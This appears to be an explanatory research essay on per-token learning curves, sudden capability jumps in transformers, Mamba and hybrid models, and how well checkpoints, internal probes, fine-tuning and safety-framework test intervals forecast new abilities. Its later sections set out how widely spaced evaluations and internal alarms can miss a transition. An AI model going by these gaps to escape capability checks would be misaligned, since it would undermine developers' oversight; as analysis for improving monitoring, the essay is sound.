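`rate_i(a) = Δ_i λ_i σ(z) (1 − σ(z)),  with z = λ_i (a − τ_i)`

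The rate at which a single token's loss falls is a bell-shaped pulse centred on that token's learning time. The area of the pulse is Δ, the total drop in the token's loss, so for a given Δ, a sharper drop produces a taller and narrower pulse. The rate at which the average loss falls is the average of all these pulses.

Wang and colleagues lined up the pulses by learning time and averaged them, which gives a typical pulse g. They also recorded the distribution p of learning times. If all tokens have roughly the same pulse, one can rebuild the total rate of improvement by placing a copy of g at every learning time and adding the copies up, an operation known as convolution:

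`−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ`

Suppose each token's loss falls by 0.8, close to the measured median. If 2% of all tokens have their learning time within a given 1,000 steps, the average loss falls by about 0.016 over those steps. If only 0.1% do so within a later 1,000 steps, it falls by 0.0008. In this example, the average loss falls more slowly because fewer tokens are left to learn at that stage, although each still improves as quickly as the early ones did.

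As long as the pulses are narrow, the average loss also gets its mathematical form from p. For example, if the number of tokens learned per step falls as τ^(−1.5), the loss above its final level falls as a^(−0.5). Wang and colleagues found that p approximately followed a power law.

They did more than 110 training runs. To study training time, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. To study the amount of data, they did 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens. To study model size, they did 60 more runs with models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters. In the last two sets, a token's "learning time" is the amount of data or the model size at which its loss falls, so only the experiment on training time produced learning curves in the usual sense.

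The large model learned tokens in a plausible order. It learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages early, those from mathematics later, and those from code last. It learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that required more context. The latest group needed more than 256 tokens of context. This dependence on context resembles the effect of distance in SSMs, but none of the models was an SSM. All were either dense or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The results therefore don't show whether an SSM's tokens would have broader pulses or be learned in a different order.

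### Does each token have one main step?

The rebuilt curves closely match the measured ones. In a check with a 19-million-parameter transformer, the convolution accounted for 95.5 to 98.8% of the variance in the rate of improvement, depending on the data and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). But these figures describe the average over all tokens. Wang and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the fits to single tokens, whose errors can cancel in the average.

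A sigmoid can also represent only one drop in loss. If a token's loss falls from 3 to 2 at step 10,000 of a 60,000-step run and from 2 to 1 at step 50,000, the best-fitting sigmoid is a gradual decline centred on step 30,000, where the loss is actually flat. A token's loss can combine several drops, as it does in Kangaslahti and colleagues' addition model.

The similarity of the pulses also comes partly from computing them from fitted sigmoids, whose slopes all have the same bell shape apart from height and width. This makes it less surprising that the averages for code, mathematics and five other kinds of text were almost identical in shape. The plots of raw losses are better evidence, and many show one clear drop. But Wang and colleagues selected tokens with a strong signal for their largest set of examples, so those examples may not be typical.

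Some tokens do not show a single improvement. The fitting procedure allows Δ to be negative for tokens whose loss rises, and these tokens reduce the total rate of improvement. Other tokens have no step within the run. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on two different mixtures of easy and hard arithmetic problems, and only 5,955 of 10,000 test problems had a learning time within the observed range in both runs. The rest were learned too early or not at all in at least one run.

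*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* (2026), by contrast, tracks the losses of individual tokens during the pretraining of OLMo-2 models and finds them noisy and highly varied, with no obvious common form. A power law still fits a substantial fraction of them well. The average loss follows a smooth power law only when it is taken over enough tokens.

Noisy data can make a steady decline hard to tell from a broad step. A more informative test than the match to the average would be to compare how well a sigmoid, a power law and a two-step curve predict checkpoints left out of the fit. Wang and colleagues have released the losses for a million tokens, so other researchers could make this comparison.

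The average loss may also follow a power law for another reason. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) traces the power law to the cross-entropy loss and the softmax that produces a model's output probabilities. When the correct distribution is sharply peaked, as it often is for the next word, this combination can make the loss fall in proportion to time^(−1/3), even if the data contain no power law. Halving the remaining loss then takes eight times as much training. If this is right, a long tail of late-learned tokens isn't needed to explain the slowdown.

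The arithmetic experiment gives some evidence that learning times matter. When problems of all ten difficulty levels were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line rather than as a power law, even though the model used the usual softmax and cross-entropy. The model learned the easy problems first and the hard ones last. So the mixture of difficulties can change the shape of the average curve, at least on this task. For ordinary text, the shape could depend on both the mixture and the use of softmax with cross-entropy.

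### Choosing data by learning time

If learning times matter, a model should train faster when it sees more of the text it is about to learn. Wang and colleagues tested this with the 290-million-parameter model. They trained it normally and estimated the learning times of a billion tokens. They ranked passages by the share of their tokens with a learning time between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. The loss on separate validation text fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

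The cause is clearer in the arithmetic task, where giving more weight to problems the model was about to learn made it learn more of them earlier but did not make the individual drops larger or steeper. Which problems were most useful also changed during training. Problems that the model had already learned, or that were still far too hard, contributed little to further progress.

This is good evidence that learning times contain useful information, but weaker evidence for sudden steps, because passages whose loss is about to fall would be a sensible choice even if their loss fell gradually. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues predicted the future loss of whole passages with power laws instead of sigmoids, and updated the mixture during training. The speed-up was about 12%, practically the same as before.

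### Transformers, Mamba and RWKV on the same text

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) report the closest comparison of architectures on ordinary text. They trained a Pythia-type transformer (160 million parameters), a Mamba model (130 million) and an RWKV-based model (169 million). RWKV is another recurrent design with a fixed-size state. Each architecture had six runs with different random seeds. For each seed, all three models received the same 1,024-token sequences in the same order.

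At a series of checkpoints, Michaelov and colleagues recorded the log probability that each model gave to about 78,000 words in sentences from the web. From step 80 onwards, the values from any two models at the same step correlated at 0.93 or higher, whether the models differed only in seed or also in architecture. Words that were hard for the transformer were generally hard for Mamba too.

The models also went through the same stages. At first, their predictions mainly followed word frequency, so "the" was probable everywhere. The predictions then came to resemble those of a bigram model, which estimates the next word from the previous word alone. For example, "coffee" becomes more probable after "strong" than it is overall. Later, the predictions came to resemble those of models that use the previous two, three and four words, and grew less similar to those of models that use fewer words.

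Chang and colleagues found this order in their transformers, and Michaelov and colleagues found it in others with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At the height of the first stage, a word's frequency, its probability after the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it together accounted for 86 to 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. This share later fell, especially in the largest models, which had presumably begun to use more complex cues.

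Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these stages may depend more on the task of predicting the next word than on the architecture. This is plausible because both architectures can easily handle short word sequences. A transformer doesn't need to find a particular token far back, and an SSM forgets little over four tokens. Even with a decay factor of 0.95, 81% of a token's contribution remains after four steps.

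### Why the retrieval results can still hold

These high correlations are compatible with the position-retrieval experiment, where Mamba2 and the transformer learned in very different ways, because the test words come from single sentences and seldom require the model to recall an exact token from far back. Michaelov and colleagues also used only sentences with no capital letters after the first word. This excludes most names, and induction heads help most with repeated names such as "Dursley".

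A correlation over all words is also insensitive to large differences on a few of them. Suppose the log-probabilities of the test words have a standard deviation of 3, and two models assign the same probabilities except on a random 2% of words, where one model's are 20 times higher. The correlation is still 0.99. If one model instead assigned every word half the probability that the other did, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though the first model's loss would be 0.69 higher.

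The runs were short (4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens) and the models were small. Michaelov and colleagues note that larger Mamba and RWKV models could behave differently. Skills that take longer to learn may not have had time to appear, but the run was probably long enough for induction heads. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that they start to form at about step 780, given the batch size of 512 and sequences of 1,024 tokens. If the transformer did form induction heads then, its correlation with Mamba stayed high anyway, which suggests that the choice of test words matters more here than the length of training.

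The two sets of results therefore seem to describe different parts of language modelling. Transformers and small Mamba models learn common words and short phrases in much the same order. They are more likely to differ on tokens that require exact recall. Researchers could check this with the 73 checkpoints that Michaelov and colleagues released from each of their 18 runs. Plotting the loss on the second half of repeated random sequences, separately for each distance between the repetitions, would show whether the transformer improves at all distances at the same time while Mamba improves at the shortest first.

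## What the curves offer for predicting and monitoring capabilities

An ability can appear suddenly in three ways. A model can gain it between two checkpoints of one training run, a large model can pass a test that a smaller one fails, or a company's new model can do something its previous one could not. Learning curves give direct evidence only about the first case. Each point on a plot of scores against model size comes from a separate finished run, and successive releases may differ in size, training data, training methods and the software around the model.

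### A jump between releases

One example from 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows later record scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

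| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The record rose from 8% to almost 100% in eight weeks, but this doesn't show the shape of any model's learning curve. The public sees only the models that OpenAI releases, so it would have seen a jump even if GPT-6 had improved smoothly throughout training.

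Part of the jump also comes from the test set-up. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score in that set-up was 62.7%, and that it scored only 17.5% at low reasoning effort. It reached 99.9% in a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. Similarly, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI obtained 38.3% from GPT-5.6 Sol by changing two settings. ARC Prize had measured 7.8%. The settings may not account for the whole difference, because the title of OpenAI's own account, *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, implies a starting score of about 13%.

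Even so, 62.7% is twice the previous record, and ARC Prize calls the result "a noticeable step-function change". Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 benchmark would have predicted this result poorly. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. Differences in set-up may also explain part of this reversal in ranking.

### Two failures of extrapolation

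Forecasting is difficult even within a single run. The transformer that Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained on position retrieval still had a flat learning curve after 5 million examples, but it solved the task about 2 million examples later. Anyone extending the curve from that point would have predicted no progress.

Extending an SSM's curve could have produced the opposite error. Suppose its accuracy had risen from 0.5% at 2 million examples to 20% at 5 million. A straight line through these points reaches 95% at about 16.5 million, but none of the SSMs reached that accuracy within 20 million. Together, the two forecasts would have ranked the models in the wrong order. Testing on more questions would not have helped, because a curve at chance doesn't show when accuracy will start to rise.

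The second failure comes from the gaps between checkpoints. Suppose a transition lasts for w training examples, checkpoints are D examples apart, and the transition is equally likely to begin at any point between two of them. If w is smaller than D, the chance that a checkpoint falls inside the transition is

`w / D`

If w = 0.2 million and D = 1 million, there is a 20% chance that a checkpoint falls during the transition. In the other 80% of cases, one checkpoint shows the old plateau and the next shows the new one.

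Getting five checkpoints inside that transition would require saving one every 40,000 examples, or 500 checkpoints instead of 20 in a run of 20 million examples. An option that needs fewer checkpoints is to wait for a jump, go back to the last checkpoint before it, and repeat that stretch of training while saving more often. This can recover the shape of the curve, but too late to serve as a warning.

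Published checkpoints of language models are often too far apart to show the shape of a transition. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how much Pythia models benefit when a random sequence repeats. The benefit, in units of loss, was 0.02 after 1.07 billion training tokens and 9.7 at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion, so the whole transition happened between the two checkpoints.

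### Forecasts from the task and the settings

Researchers can use the power laws for plateau length to forecast a plateau before training starts, but only for a task that has already been studied. Zucchet and colleagues fitted their laws to completed runs, and the exponents changed with the task, architecture and optimiser. To forecast a plateau on a new task, researchers would first have to observe several shorter plateaus on easier versions of it. This could help them plan an experiment, but it doesn't help with an ability that no model has shown yet.

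Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads is easier to apply because it needs only the batch size and the sequence length. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula predicts the first signs of induction heads at about 0.8 billion tokens. The copying that Howe measured appeared somewhat later, between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, which is reasonably close for a forecast of first signs. But the formula came years after researchers discovered induction heads, and it predicts the same timing for every random seed.

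### Forecasts from inside the model

A progress measure can reveal improvement that the loss hides, but researchers have to know what to measure. Computing the attention progress measure requires knowing the correct attention pattern, and searching for quiet features requires a list of useful intermediate results. Zucchet and colleagues note that researchers can typically derive such measures only after the ability has emerged.

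Howe tested how well a forecast works once this knowledge exists by predicting when each of 30 two-layer transformers would learn to copy from an earlier occurrence. The models had identical settings but different seeds, and were trained on an artificial language with repeated passages. The warning signal was the previous-token head, the first half of an induction head. When its score passed 0.10, the rule predicted that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps later.

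A warning system also needs tests on models that never acquire the ability, to measure how often it raises false alarms. Howe trained 15 further models that could not learn to copy this way. Ten were trained on a language without repetition, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm.

Howe then finalized the rule, published it and trained new models. In the first of these blind tests, which used a wider model and less repetition, copying appeared within the predicted window in all 10 runs. In the second, which used a new language, it did so in 9 out of 10.

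In a third language, the "trap" language, the previous token helps to predict the next one even if nothing repeats. The previous-token head therefore forms even in models that cannot learn to copy, so its formation does not guarantee that copying will follow. The table compares the signals. A rank correlation of 1 means that a signal puts the runs in exactly the order in which they learned to copy.

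| Language | Signal | Rank correlation | Median warning (steps) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 10 |
| Simple | Loss below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 | – |
| Trap | Previous-token head | – | – | 10 of 10 |
| Trap | Previous-token head and early signs of copying | 1.000 | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |

The loss ranked the runs as well as the previous-token head did, but only because it fell when the transition had almost begun. The loss threshold was also the best one Howe could find with hindsight. A high correlation alone is therefore poor evidence that a signal gives useful warning.

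The fixed delay of about 975 steps did not hold for all settings either. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Howe found that a ratio was more stable, with copying appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. The final rule predicts that copying will appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times that step, and it was correct in all five runs of a third blind test, which used a new learning rate.

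This range is wide, however. An alarm at step 5,500 would predict that the model will learn to copy between steps 6,100 and 7,500. All 30 of the original models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so someone who had seen earlier runs with the same settings could forecast this almost as precisely without looking inside the model. The ratio is more useful for settings that nobody has tried.

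Of these methods, Howe's has given the best advance warning, but only for one well-understood ability in small models. Checkpoints from larger public models show the same order of events but don't allow a precise forecast. In OLMo-2, for example, the previous-token head had formed by 1 billion tokens, but the model could not yet copy. It could copy by the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens.

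Other signals did worse under the same scrutiny. In Howe's experiments on grokking, one probe seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs. It had mostly detected Howe's changes to the training procedure rather than the approaching ability. An alarm based on the overall size of the weights worked on ordinary runs but gave no warning when Howe controlled that size during training. A company that changes its training recipe would therefore have to retest its monitors.

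Monitoring also has to continue after an ability appears. The induction score of the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, rose to 0.93 and later fell to 0.36.

### Partial success and timetables from earlier runs

Per-token accuracy can give early warning when a model learns some parts of a task before others. Mamba2 succeeded at the two ends of the sequence long before its average accuracy was high, which was evidence that it could learn position retrieval at least in part. The transformer's 200 accuracy curves all rose together, so they gave no more warning than their average did.

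Early partial success can show that a model has begun to learn something, but it may not show how soon the model will finish. In the simple language, the slight improvement in copying before the transition had a correlation of −0.03 with the time of the transition, so it was useless for ranking the runs. In the trap language, early signs of copying were useful for ruling out false alarms.

For ordinary text, a completed run can help predict when the loss on particular tokens will drop in a repeat with the same data and similar settings. Wang and colleagues plotted the loss on the same tokens in three runs with different seeds, and the main drops came at similar times. Their second data-selection experiment, which relied on extrapolated loss curves for whole passages, shows that such forecasts can be useful. Researchers can fit the curves once and reuse them for further runs on the same data.

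A timetable of abilities drawn from earlier training runs can't include an ability that none of those runs reached. It may also be unreliable when several parts of a task are equally difficult. In Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, for instance, the model learned the output bits in a different order depending on the random seed. Tokens in ordinary text differ greatly in frequency and in the context needed to predict them, which probably makes the order in which models learn them more stable.

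### Fine-tuning as an early test

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* describes a way to use it to predict abilities that a model does not yet show. The method starts from a simple model of how accuracy depends on the pretraining loss L:

`accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B`

Accuracy stays at the baseline B until the loss falls below E, then rises with slope A. Fine-tuning on more examples raises E, so the ability appears in weaker models. If D is the number of examples, the shift follows

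`E = k (log D)^α + C`

where k, α and C are constants that researchers fit to the results. To predict when a model will show the ability without fine-tuning, they extend this curve down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance on four tests, then compared the predictions with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions of E were within 0.1 of the true value. The table shows how much more compute went into the first model with the ability than into the models used for the earliest successful prediction.

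| Test | Compute ratio |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

These are tests on past data, since the researchers already knew that the larger models had the abilities. They also made one real forecast, that LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so the forecast remains untested.

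The method connects jumps during training with jumps across model sizes by using checkpoints from one run to predict the abilities of larger models. This works because models of different sizes performed about equally well on these tests when their pretraining loss was the same. But it takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to fine-tune many checkpoints on different amounts of data. They also have to know which ability to look for and have examples of it.

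A forecast about current commercial models went worse. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a prediction, registered before scoring, about the model size at which restraint in giving advice would emerge. One predicted point was the step from the mini to the base version of GPT-5.4. The prediction failed in all four closed model families, as did a similar one about handling safety. Emotional calibration emerged more robustly across families, but the researchers identified this pattern only afterwards. The test involved neither fine-tuning nor learning curves, so it doesn't count against those methods, but it shows why a pattern found in old results needs to be tested on new ones.

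### How much the random seed matters

A company usually trains its largest model only once, so it cannot see what a different seed would have produced. Zhao and colleagues found that the seed can matter a great deal near the point where an ability appears. They varied the share of exam questions in the data used to further train a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. At 5%, most of the 80 runs scored near zero because the models did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters. Above 20%, all 80 scored around or above random guessing. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did so reliably at 10%.

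A forecast for a single run near such a threshold should therefore be a probability. If 30% of runs succeed, five runs will all fail 17% of the time, and a researcher could easily conclude that the model was too small. If the first run succeeded, the researcher might instead conclude that the ability appears reliably at this size.

The random seed can also change when a model learns a task. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition with 40 seeds, and some runs learned the task thousands of epochs before others. Their 40 image-classification runs, by contrast, all went through the same stages.

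The task itself did not cause this difference. When Hu and colleagues removed components that stabilise training from the image classifier, its runs began to vary as well. Stabilising the training on modular addition made those runs vary less. In Howe's experiment, the slowest of 30 runs took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. No single margin of error for seeds suits every forecast, so researchers have to measure the variation for each training set-up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, also discusses comparing seeds to test how reliable a forecast is.

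### When many small transitions average out

Sudden transitions may well matter less for large models than the small experiments suggest. A broad ability such as programming may depend on thousands of small skills. Even if a model learns each skill suddenly, it learns them at different times, so its overall score rises smoothly.

Suppose a test covers N skills equally, the model learns each one at an independent random time, and it has learned about half of them so far. The typical deviation of its score from the expected curve is then

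`0.5 / √N`

This is 50 percentage points for one skill, 5 points for 100 skills and half a point for 10,000. On this view, researchers should forecast broad performance by extrapolating the total score and need not track each skill.

The evidence from language models partly supports this. Wang and colleagues' per-token curves often contain clear steps, but their average falls smoothly. Forecasts can also reach much further ahead once an ability has begun to improve. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* cites predictions by OpenAI across a 1,000-fold difference in compute, compared with at most about fourfold for abilities still at chance.

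But the argument depends on the skills developing independently. In position retrieval, the transformer learned all 200 positions together, so averaging over them did not smooth its curve. If many tasks in a larger model share a mechanism, they could also improve together, as happens when induction heads form early in training.

The argument also assumes that a model gets credit for each skill separately, but some tasks require several skills at once. If a task needs 20 independent skills and the model has each with a probability of 90%, it has all of them only 12% of the time. At 99%, it has all of them 82% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for exact-match scoring, but this jump is not an artefact of the metric, because a model that lacks one of the skills can't finish the task. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that a model learns to predict a single token only after it has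 learned every regularity that token depends on.

Particular abilities can therefore change unexpectedly even when broad scores improve smoothly. The overall trend is probably reliable enough to forecast average exam results, but anyone worried about a specific dangerous task has to test that task, and preferably its component skills too.

### Official rules on testing during training

AI companies' early safety frameworks based the timing of tests on compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. Effective compute is a measure that also accounts for better training methods. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed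 for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to choose and justify their own trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life cycle, rather than setting a numerical interval. These can depend on, for example, time, training compute or the stage of development. Neither the code nor the three original frameworks require per-token learning curves.

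Such intervals could miss the transformer's transition in position retrieval, which comes at 7 million examples, if the last test were at 5 million. For a model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to the number of examples.

| Interval between tests | Next test (million examples) | Training after the transition before the next test (million examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10 | 3 |
| Fourfold | 20 | 13 |
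| Sixfold | 30 | 23 |

The comparison is only an illustration, because companies also test finished models before release, and dangerous abilities may develop quite differently from position retrieval. But it does show that when the intervals between tests grow with compute, a late transition can go unnoticed for longer than an early one.

A company can set its alarm level below the level of ability it considers dangerous. This margin works well if the ability rises gradually, because at least one test is then likely to take place while the model is within the margin. If the model passes through the whole margin between two tests, the company gets no warning. Fine-tuning a checkpoint on the task before each test would help, since it can bring out an ability earlier than prompting does. Barez and colleagues also think tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance, and suggest that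 a model's internals may reveal an ability sooner.

Per-token curves could make existing tests more informative with little extra work. A company that already tests each checkpoint could save the loss on every answer token and the results for each kind of question. These records would show whether a flat average hides progress on some parts of the task. They would not have given earlier warning of the transformer's jump in position retrieval, so a company would still need more frequent checkpoints or a signal from inside the model.

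### What would change for hybrid models

Partial success may be a more useful warning sign in hybrids than in transformers. On position retrieval, hybrids began improving early, as SSMs did, but then improved steeply later. A forecast based on the slow early improvement might therefore correctly indicate that the model was learning the task but overestimate how long it would take.

Internal signals could fail in a different way. A hybrid might learn to copy without forming the previous-token head that Howe's alarm detects, so the alarm would not go off. A recurrent layer or a short convolution could do that head's job instead, as the convolution did in Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer attention model. A probe that checks whether a token's vector contains the identity of the previous token, whichever layer put it there, might be more reliable.

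Forecasts based on pretraining loss would also need new tests. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* uses only transformers and cautions that SSMs may have different abilities at the same loss. Li and Merrill's comparison supports this concern, since their hybrid's advantage in loss almost disappeared where copying was enough to predict the next token. A hybrid and a transformer with equal average loss could therefore differ in how well they copy.

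Barez and colleagues list transferring interpretability methods beyond transformers among the field's open problems. The checkpoints Ai2 published from its small hybrid models are a practical place to start looking for early warnings. Researchers could measure when these models learn to copy over different distances, and whether the previous-token head or the more general probe gives any warning beforehand. They would have to set the alarm thresholds on some of the models and test them on the others.
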